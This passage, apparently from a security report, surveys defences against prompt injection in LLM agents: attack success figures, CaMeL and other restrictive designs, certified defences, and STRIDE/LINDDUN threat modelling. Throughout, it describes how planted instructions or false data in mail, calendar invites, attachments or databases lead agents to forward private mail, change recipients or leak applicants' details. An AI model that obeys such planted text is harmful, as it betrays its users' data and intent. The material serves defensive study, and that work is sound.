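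The number of attempts matters for a mail assistant because a stranger can send it any number of messages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

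### Differential privacy

For a few classes of attack, researchers have proved limits that hold for every technique. Testing could not establish such limits, however many attacks failed. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets such a limit on membership inference.

Suppose the company trains its assistant on old mail, and an outsider wants to know whether one particular letter was in the training data. Let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ only in that letter. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

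Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. When ε is small, the two training sets produce almost the same range of models, so the finished model reveals little about the letter. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much any single record can influence training and by adding random noise.

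The outsider may query the assistant, study its parameters or use a technique that somebody publishes next year. In the end he has to answer yes or no. Let *S* be the set of models for which he would answer yes. The left side of the inequality is then his true-positive rate, the chance that he says yes when the letter was in the data. The probability on the right is his false-positive rate, the chance that he says yes when it wasn't. So

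true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

This formula doesn't depend on the attack technique, so it covers all of them. If δ is practically zero, ε = 1, and the outsider accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, his true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. He does hardly better than someone who ignores the model and says yes at random 1% of the time.

If ε = 8, the same calculation gives 2,981 × 1%, or 2,981%, which is useless as a bound because no rate can exceed 100%. Exchanging *D* and *D*′ gives a second bound of 99.97%, which is barely better. The guarantee does limit an outsider who can tolerate very few false positives. If he accepts only one in 100,000, his true-positive rate is at most about 3%. Anyone who reads that a model is "differentially private" therefore needs to know ε to judge how much protection that provides.

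The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If nine replies quote the letter in full, it appears in ten records, and an ε of 1 for each record becomes 10 for the group. At 1% false positives, that bound is useless too. Differential privacy does not stop a thief from copying the training data, or an assistant from forwarding mail from the live mailbox.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied five privacy defences that have no formal guarantee and found that earlier tests had underestimated their leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five matched a well-tuned version of differentially private training, even though its privacy parameter, ε, was so large that the formal bound gave no meaningful guarantee. Limiting the influence of every record apparently still helped against real attacks. Of the available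 evidence, this study comes closest to a direct comparison between defences tested on known attacks and a defence designed for the whole class of attacks, but it covers only privacy.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee against evasion. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) applied it to images in four steps.

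1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and answer with the most common label.
3. From the votes, estimate the probability *p* that a noisy copy receives this label, choosing a cautiously low value.
4. Calculate the radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the answer.

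The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. A change of size *r* can reduce the label's probability from *p* to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). If *r* is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*), this probability stays above one half, so the label still wins the vote.

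With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The certificate covers every change within that distance, regardless of how an attacker finds it. Because *p* is an estimate, the certificate can be wrong, and Cohen and colleagues set the chance of this at 0.1% per image.

A radius of 0.64 is small in practice. Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73. A standard test image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. Brightening all of them by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is a change of about 1.52, even though nobody would notice it. The guarantee covers neither change, though the classifier may well still label the altered images correctly.

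Adding more noise increases the radius but reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, with a classifier that correctly labelled 67% of unaltered images. For a radius of 3, they could guarantee a correct answer for only 12% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%.

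### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that reads a stranger's message. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models. They recommend restricting the system around the model instead, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees.

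| Pattern | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads any outside text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something safe, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | One model reads outside text but has no tools; another has tools but never sees the text |
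| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before any outside text arrives |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer |

Suppose a manager tells the mail assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant first commits to reading the calendar and sending one message to that address. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a third action or change the recipient, but he can still change what the message says. If the task is to answer a message from the attacker, planted text might get the assistant to look up private information and hide it in the reply.

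Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss these gaps for each design, but they reason about the trade-offs without measuring them. Their e-mail example also confirms the weakness of a list of approved recipients. Even if the assistant may write only to the user's colleagues, an attacker can use it to ask one of them to approve something dangerous.

Checking what leaves the system is simpler still. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each outgoing answer leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The secrets were specific items planted for the test, which probably made them easy to check for, but a company can't list everything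 in its mailbox that would be damaging to reveal.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. For the mail assistant it would work as follows.

1. A privileged model sees the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but no incoming mail. It writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
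3. When the program needs a fact from a message, a quarantined model without tools reads the message and returns the fact as a value. The privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the company's policies on which values may go where.

If the manager asks for a reply confirming a customer's delivery date, the program has steps for finding the date and sending the reply. A planted instruction to forward last month's correspondence has no effect on the program, because it has no forwarding step. At worst, the quarantined model returns a false date or some unwanted text. The policies are there to catch private information that might leave this way.

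Narisetty and colleagues report that in tests by CaMeL's own designers on AgentDojo, no injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The defended agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and had to process nearly three times as much text.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found greater drawbacks when they tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to several others. CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, but on a separate set of professional tasks it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The security gain came mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so they couldn't show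 whether CaMeL would help that model against a better attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies in its last step. With policies on, the loss can be greater. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) because its restrictions made many of them impossible. The rival system proposed in that paper completed roughly twice as many.

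The choice of tasks affects these figures considerably. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, find that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing what it finds. A design that fixes the plan in advance loses little usefulness on the other 91. *AgentDyn*'s own 60 tasks all require such changes and include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks. Some detectors did even worse. They couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, so the agents they protected completed almost nothing.

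This may be unavoidable for some work. If the manager wants every meeting request in her inbox added to the calendar, a stranger's message has to cause an action. Designers usually respond by asking the user to confirm each action, but people who confirm forty actions a day soon stop reading what they are confirming.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

Nobody appears to have compared a prompt injection defence tuned to known attacks with a design that limits what any injected text can cause, using the same model, tasks and adaptive attacker for both. Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including both kinds, on the same tasks, but by default they used one fixed attack.

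Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests of a restrictive design, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. They used one hand-written attack and a small open model, and they suspect that disguising the instructions from Progent also made them less persuasive to the agent. They work for a company that builds tools on this principle, but they say that their result and Nasr and colleagues' figures don't form a controlled comparison.

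Restrictive designs performed poorly in at least one test. *INFUSE* (2026) describes trials of Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that can run commands on a computer. Neither design clearly reduced successful attacks in tests with five models and 200 attack cases for each arrangement. The researchers had adapted both designs themselves, and they warn against applying the result to other versions. But a company using CaMeL would also have to adapt it to its own system, and could make similar mistakes.

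### Where the guarantee ends

A proof that a defence stops one class of attacks is useful only to the extent that real attackers use that class. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) questioned the usual assumption that an attacker may change an image only slightly. They looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to obey that rule and found no convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who can choose any image can also look for an unaltered one that the classifier already gets wrong. Small changes are convenient to study because they can be defined exactly, but that doesn't mean attackers will limit themselves to them.

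*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang et al., 2019) examines what happens when attackers use other kinds of change. It introduces new attacks that add effects such as fog and snow to an image. Training a model to resist one or several kinds of distortion did not make it robust against kinds it had not been trained on. These defences came from training and had no certificates, so the results don't contradict the proofs for randomised smoothing, but they do suggest that protection inside a certified radius won't extend to fog.

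The same limit applies to agents. The CaMeL paper excludes from its threat model attacks that only change what the user reads, such as planted text that makes the assistant summarise a contract misleadingly. It also demonstrates side channels, through which private information leaks indirectly from the way a program runs.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in defences that separate instructions from data. Their attacker plants text that the agent trusts as data, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent still does what its user asked, but with false information. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the defences they tested, while planted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. Most of the defences they studied could not reliably prevent attacks that used planted data. An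 analyst who had defined the threat as "an outsider makes the assistant act against its user's wishes" would have included both methods. The designers had protected against a narrower class of attacks, in which the model mistakes data for an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another boundary between agents. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second summarises the result, and a third sends the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protects all three. But the second agent puts the summary into its request to the third, which treats the whole request as coming from its own user. The third agent therefore follows an instruction planted in the database and also sends the applicants' details to an outsider.

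They proved that this can happen in almost any such hierarchy of agents that reads untrusted data, even if every agent is secure by itself. Their solution is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, this stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded, but it reduced the share of completed professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

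## How well do analysts find threats by working from categories?

In the most detailed study of STRIDE, about four in five of the threats that students wrote down were sound, but the students missed around two thirds of those they could have found. The study counted omissions against a list of known threats, so it can't measure how well STRIDE helps people anticipate new ones. Tests on AI systems also show that an attack can fit a category without the category leading anyone to think of it.

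### From a diagram to a list of threats

Practitioners call this work threat modelling. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes it using four questions from Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, how to respond, and whether the result is good enough. STRIDE helps mainly with finding what can go wrong.

1. Draw a data flow diagram. It shows external entities (people or systems outside the analyst's control), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them.
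2. Mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Write down the assumptions too, such as whether an outsider can listen to network traffic.
3. Take each element in turn and ask which of the six categories apply to it.
4. Write each threat as a sentence about who could do what harm, and leave out how.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, give the chart that matches elements to categories.

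| Element | Categories that apply |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | All six |

The simple diagram of the mail assistant has one process, one data store and two data flows, so the chart reduces the analyst's questions from 24 to 15.

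Leaving the technique out of a threat entry takes some discipline. "A sender gets the assistant to forward private mail" is a better entry than "a sender hides instructions in white text", because the team may cross off the second as soon as it has dealt with white text.

STRIDE as Microsoft taught it, however, combines six categories with a list of known attacks. After matching an element to a category, the analyst consults a catalogue of 12 threat trees, whose leaves are template threats such as a man-in-the-middle attack on an encrypted connection. The analyst then keeps the templates that fit the assumptions.

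### A process that reads attachments

Suppose the company adds a process to its mail assistant. The process opens each PDF attachment, uses a language model to pick out the sender's name, the amounts and any requests, and passes these to the part of the assistant that acts on them. A trust boundary lies between the sender and this process because anyone can send an attachment. All six threat categories apply to the process.

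| Category | Threat | A known attack that would realise it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's document passes as a supplier's | Planting a false sender's name in text that the model trusts as data |
| Tampering | An outsider makes the process pass on false amounts | Planting instructions that give the model a different total |
| Repudiation | A customer orders goods through an attachment and can later deny it | Log forging, in which text from the document creates a false entry in the log |
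| Information disclosure | A sender learns something about other customers' documents | Membership inference, if the company trained the model on old attachments |
| Denial of service | Genuine attachments go unread or wait too long | A sponge attack in a single document |
| Elevation of privilege | A sender gets the assistant to do what only employees may order | Planting instructions to forward mail |

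The middle column would also apply to an office where a clerk opens the post, which suggests that it includes no attack techniques. The last column depends on what researchers have published so far. Prompt injection has no row of its own because attackers could use it to carry out several of the threats, so an analyst who fills in only the first two columns may never think of it.

The table doesn't rank the threats, and their ranking depends on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to language-model systems, rates wasting a model's computation as more severe when the attacker needs no privileges than when the attacker needs high ones. The attachment process fits the more severe case, since a stranger needs only an e-mail address to attack it.

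### Microsoft's additions for AI

In November 2019, Microsoft published extra guidance for AI systems, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which mainly changes where analysts draw the trust boundaries. Analysts should include training data and the systems that store it in the diagram, and assume that an attacker has already corrupted both the data and whoever supplied it. For the attachment process, they would add the folder of old documents that the model learned from and ask how anyone would notice if somebody had altered it.

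Marshall and colleagues also translate machine-learning attacks into terms that security engineers already use, under the heading "traditional parallels". Altering an input to get a specific wrong answer corresponds to elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. Altering it to get any wrong answer corresponds to denial of service, and reconstructing private training data corresponds to information disclosure. They treat membership inference as a privacy issue that a different team should handle.

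Other analysts would classify some of these differently. NIST, for example, puts evasion under integrity, which is closer to tampering. The disagreement is harmless if the team still writes the threat down, but it makes two teams' lists hard to compare.

Some of the 2019 review questions still apply to newer attacks. One is whether an attacker could embarrass the company by forcing its product to carry out specific actions. That covers planted instructions, although few companies then had a language model reading their email. But Marshall and colleagues evidently didn't expect categories to be enough, because they also tell teams to collect news stories about attacks on similar products, and much of their guidance covers attacks one by one.

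### Fifty-seven students and a newspaper system

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people perform with STRIDE. The 57 participants, all master's students in computer science, had three lectures of two and a half hours each, which is more training than most practitioners at Microsoft received. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The system had 50 pages of documentation and no security controls, and the teams could use Microsoft's threat trees.

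Two of the researchers independently marked the teams' reports. They checked for errors of commission (threats that were wrong, too vague or ruled out by the stated assumptions) and errors of omission (applicable threats that the team had not reported).

| Average for the ten teams | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 |
| Precision: share of reported threats that were correct | 81% |
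| Recall: share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% |
| Correct threats per hour spent looking for them | 1.8 |

Analysts found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 an hour including the time they spent writing them up.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones, three times the average. It had chosen the smallest part of the system, with seven elements. Another team found 8 threats and missed 52. The nine teams other than the best one found 29% of the applicable threats between them. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more threats.

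Students missed the most threats in the denial of service category, nearly three times as many as they identified correctly. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that everyone forgot. They suspected that the students were overwhelmed, since the trees held up to 20 templates for this category alone. For repudiation, the students reported as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because they could not describe a realistic way for the harm to occur.

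The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most apparently did not realize how much they had missed. Teams that had more trouble identifying threats also found more of them. If a company asked its own staff whether their analysis was complete, those who said yes would probably be the ones who had missed more threats.

In the third year, 16 more students, working in four teams, added login and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were over three times as large. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, close to the earlier results, although four teams are too few to prove much.

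These students had also drafted security requirements before they used STRIDE. All four teams had assumed that users would log in somehow, even though the assignment told them to address login. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked how customers could tell the real system from a fake one, and they required sessions to expire. This suggests that the categories direct people's attention to things they would otherwise ignore. However, there was no control group, and a second look at the system might have helped whatever method they used.

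Scandariato and colleagues calculated recall by counting omissions against the applicable templates in Microsoft's trees, around 60 for each team. They accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched one of the templates, so a team that thought of something new would have scored an error. The study shows that novices given six categories and a catalogue don't identify all the threats in the catalogue. It leaves open whether the categories would have led them to threats outside it, and the durability argument depends on categories doing that.

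### Variants, diagrams and priorities

Later experiments have mostly tested parts of the procedure. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared two ways for analysts to go through the diagram, using 45 students. Some took one element at a time, while others took one interaction at a time, such as a customer sending a request to a server. Microsoft's documentation describes the second approach as better suited to experts, but the students who used it did slightly better. The difference was not significant in precision or in correct threats per hour. Both groups found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. The original experiment had found a significant difference between the two approaches only in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

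Completeness is difficult to test because nobody has a full list of threats for a real system. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, complain that threat analysis has no "definition-of-done", so somebody has to spend time checking the results. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied this checking by asking 98 students in two countries to separate real threats from invented ones in a list. Those who already had a sequence diagram, which shows messages between components in time order, gained no measurable benefit from also having a data flow diagram, although students considered it useful. The experiment provides little evidence about how many threats people overlook when they have to identify threats themselves, but it casts doubt on data flow diagrams,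 one of the procedure's basic tools.

Counting threats also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk first, in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in the time available, so the two methods would have scored equally on Scandariato and colleagues' measure, but those who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

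### STRIDE-AI and ThreatFinderAI

Researchers have adapted the procedure to machine learning by adding elements that an ordinary diagram lacks. One adaptation is STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2021. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the analyst starts with the assets at each stage, from collecting data to running the finished model. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate, then uses the answers to identify the threat. If the company's training examples could be mislabeled, for instance, the property is integrity and the STRIDE category is tampering.

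STRIDE-AI keeps the six categories but changes what the analyst applies them to, and the analyst still has to work out the failures by hand. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) object in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* that this manual work makes the method hard to scale or to repeat when a system changes, and that its evaluation covered only one case and involved no users.

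Their own tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates the search. The user chooses what to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The program then looks up threats related to those symbols in catalogues from ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency), OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. The user discards the threats that don't apply, and the program suggests controls for the rest. Users can also estimate how often something might go wrong and what it would cost, and the program simulates the losses.

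Von der Assen and colleagues tried the program on a law firm's plan to have a language model draft objection letters. It proposed six threats to the confidentiality of customer data. The firm did not plan to train a model on that data, so the user filtered out threats from the training stage. In the three that remained, customer data could leak through the prompt, appear in the output, or be stolen from the database where the firm already kept it. Although these threats came from a catalogue, each describes a harm without specifying the attack technique.

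In a second test, four experts used industry reports and research papers to identify 44 threats to a healthcare platform. ThreatFinderAI's collection of 96 threats contained all 44. Seven people without security training then used the program on the same platform, and four of them, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat. This is far better than the students did with STRIDE, but the task was easier because the program had already listed every correct answer. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the users kept. The result also depends on someone keeping the catalogues up to date with new attacks.

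### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared a STRIDE-based method with two others on a working system. A small company uses the system to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and to write market reports for them, partly with language models. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Microsoft's chart would produce 166 questions for a system this size. The researchers examined only the four processes that involve AI and the data flowing into and out of them.

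The STRIDE-based method, called the AI-as-a-Service framework, lists threats for four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process. ADMIn starts from attacks on a system's training data, model and inputs. The researchers themselves applied these two methods and a third, ThreatFinderAI, and checked the results against OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, one of which didn't apply.

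| OWASP risk | STRIDE-based | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | no | no | no |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
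| Misinformation | no | no | no |

The first row counts against working from categories. The system in that row reads attachments from outsiders, and the best-known way to attack such a system is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. At least two STRIDE categories could cover this attack, tampering and elevation of privilege. Yet the researchers found it with the two methods whose catalogues named it and not with the method built on STRIDE. That method came out in 2024, when prompt injection was already well known, so finding the attack did not require foresight.

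The scoring may overstate the gap. OWASP's mixed list includes prompt injection as a technique, and a method that describes harms will score poorly when it is checked for techniques by name. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also scored conservatively, giving no credit where the match was unclear. The STRIDE-based method did include evasion, which they describe in terms very close to prompt injection, as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing.

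They were less strict about poisoning. The STRIDE-based method lists model poisoning but not data poisoning, and they accepted that an analyst could cover data poisoning under tampering. By the same reasoning, prompt injection would have counted as covered, and all three methods would then have covered the same four of the nine risks.

The STRIDE-based method already contained a list of attacks from earlier machine-learning research, including membership inference and model extraction, so it did not work purely from categories. The comparison is therefore partly between an older list and newer ones. It also covered only one system, and the same researchers applied the methods and marked the results.

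All three methods failed to bring out excessive agency and supply-chain threats, and these shared failures are more awkward for both sides. An attack catalogue can easily miss excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than its task requires, because it is a decision by the system's designers and not something an attacker does. The category "elevation of privilege" should prompt an analyst to ask what the process is allowed to do that a stranger isn't, but the STRIDE-based method didn't bring out excessive agency either. The supply-chain gap has a simpler cause, which is that none of the methods had symbols for software libraries or similar components from outside suppliers, and analysts who go through a diagram element by element won't ask about something that isn't on it.

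Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They had read a report of the results but had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven measures. The STRIDE-based method scored higher than ADMIn for finding important threats and for revealing ones the team would have missed, even though ADMIn covered prompt injection. One probable reason is that much of ADMIn concerns attacks on a company's own models, and this company rents its models from a supplier. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that the team would not have thought of it on its own, whatever headings it used.

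### Language models as analysts

Several groups now use language models for the analysis. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), Adamov, Fucci and colleagues checked tools' output against known security flaws rather than an expert's list. They used two practice applications whose makers had deliberately included 70 flaws in total, and counted how many matched at least one threat in each tool's output. The tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws.

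| Tool | Cloud application (7 flaws) | Banking application (63 flaws) | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 4 | 35 | 44% |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram and description only | 7 | 46 | 24% |
| ThreMoLIA, best combined result | 7 | 58 | 7% |

Microsoft's tool applies stored rules based on STRIDE to a diagram. ThreMoLIA supplies STRIDE, ATT&CK, ATLAS and several OWASP lists to the language model GPT-5. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer service, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all of them. But those ten flaws account for less than half of the difference between the tools. Of the other 60 flaws, Microsoft's tool missed 35% and ThreMoLIA missed 8%.

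This supports using categories and attack lists together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because nobody ran ThreMoLIA with STRIDE alone. Its best result also combines two runs with extra documentation. Adamov and colleagues were testing a tool they had developed themselves, and they did not count false positives because, they argued, a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. A tool that produced thousands of vague threats could therefore score very well. GPT-5 may also have learned about the two applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to try to prevent this from affecting the results.

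Smaller models have trouble applying the categories. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy gave eight small, freely available models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. Larger models generally did better but still weren't reliable enough for real use, and extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't consistently help. Some models invented categories or gave explanations that contradicted their labels. Sorting six given threats is much easier than finding them. The result may not hold for large commercial models.

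LINDDUN is a set of seven categories that privacy analysts use for harms such as linking records to a person or disclosing data. In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) argue that it leaves out membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model), so they also gave language models a collection of AI-specific attacks. In their sample output, however, a model inversion attack appears under LINDDUN's heading for disclosure. The category already covered the attack, but they still thought a language model would need the attack's name to find it. They checked reliability by measuring how much different language models agreed, which would not reveal a threat that all of them had missed.

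## What makes a threat taxonomy go out of date?

A threat taxonomy goes out of date when something happens that doesn't fit any of its categories. It can lack the name of an attack and still have a category for it, as LINDDUN did with model inversion. Four questions help show whether an apparently new attack falls outside the existing categories.

1. Does it violate a security property that the taxonomy doesn't mention?
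2. Does it harm an asset, or a person, that the taxonomy doesn't cover?
3. Does the attacker use an access path that the taxonomy left out or assumed to be closed?
4. Does it come from an actor that the taxonomy doesn't count as a source of threats?

If every answer is no, the attack is a new technique and the taxonomy doesn't need to change. Suppose a stranger finds a way to plant instructions for the mail assistant in a recorded voice message. The property at risk is still confidentiality, the asset is still private mail, and a stranger is still sending the company a message. Only the attack catalogue needs a new entry. But if a competitor copies the assistant's model and the company's list of assets covers only mail, the company has to add the model to the list.

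To judge whether a new attack makes a taxonomy out of date, an analyst has to use the taxonomy's wording from before the attack, because almost anything fits "integrity" if the word can be redefined afterwards. Under the Berkeley taxonomy's 2006 wording, privacy attacks and misuse by a model's own user would both fall outside the categories.

A taxonomy also can't go out of date on a subject it doesn't cover. STRIDE lists violations but not who commits them, so a new kind of attacker doesn't make it outdated. But it also gives its users no prompt to consider new attackers. A company that applies six categories to four elements for each of three kinds of actor has 72 questions to answer, and a fourth kind of actor adds 24 more. Those extra questions are a good reason to leave actors out of the taxonomy, but a company that includes them may be tempted to avoid the work by forcing a new kind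 of actor under an existing heading.

### LINDDUN and the privacy threats that STRIDE missed

STRIDE covers privacy mainly through information disclosure, but many privacy harms involve only people who are allowed to see the data. A sales manager with legitimate access to both orders and complaints could combine them and work out that a customer is seriously ill, and a STRIDE analysis would probably find nothing wrong.

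Deng and colleagues (2011) proposed LINDDUN in *A privacy threat analysis framework* to fill this gap. Three of these researchers later ran the study in which students used STRIDE. LINDDUN's current categories are as follows.

| Category | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting pieces of data about a person or group | The assistant builds a profile from a customer's orders and complaints |
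| Identifying | Working out who somebody is | The style of an anonymous complaint reveals its author |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to tie a person to something they did or said | A log shows which employee wrote to a regulator |
| Detecting | Learning that something exists without reading it | An automatic reply reveals that somebody has an open complaint |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing more personal data than necessary | The assistant keeps every attachment indefinitely |
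| Unawareness and unintervenability | Leaving people uninformed or without control over their data | Customers don't know that a model reads their letters |
| Non-compliance | Breaking privacy law, standards or the company's own policy | The company had promised not to use the letters for training |

LINDDUN's non-repudiation category is the reverse of STRIDE's repudiation. A company wants a log that proves a customer ordered goods through the assistant, but the same kind of log is a threat to an employee who reports wrongdoing in confidence. One category could not describe both threats, because STRIDE covers threats to the system and its owner, while LINDDUN covers threats to the people whose data the system holds.

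LINDDUN's threats involve properties and assets that STRIDE's original wording did not cover. Deng and colleagues covered them in a second list and left STRIDE's six headings unchanged. They also kept much of STRIDE's procedure, including the data flow diagram and the threat trees, so a team that knows one method can learn the other fairly easily, though it then has two analyses to do.

LINDDUN has kept its initials since 2011, but some of its wording has changed. "Disclosure of information" became "data disclosure", which now includes collecting too much data. Membership inference arguably belongs under "detecting", since an outsider learns that a document was in the training data without reading it, but an analyst would need to know quite a lot about models to think of looking there.

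### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a danger very similar to prompt injection in 1988, though prompt injection looked like a new kind of danger when the term appeared in 2022. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare let it write files in its home directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

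The problem, according to Hardy, is that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare authorized it to write statistics, the customer authorized it to write the customer's output, and it could not specify which authority it was using. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission.

The directory held other sensitive files and would hold more in future, so forbidding the name of the billing file would not have solved the problem. Tymshare instead let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Its rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the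 billing file unless they had one themselves.

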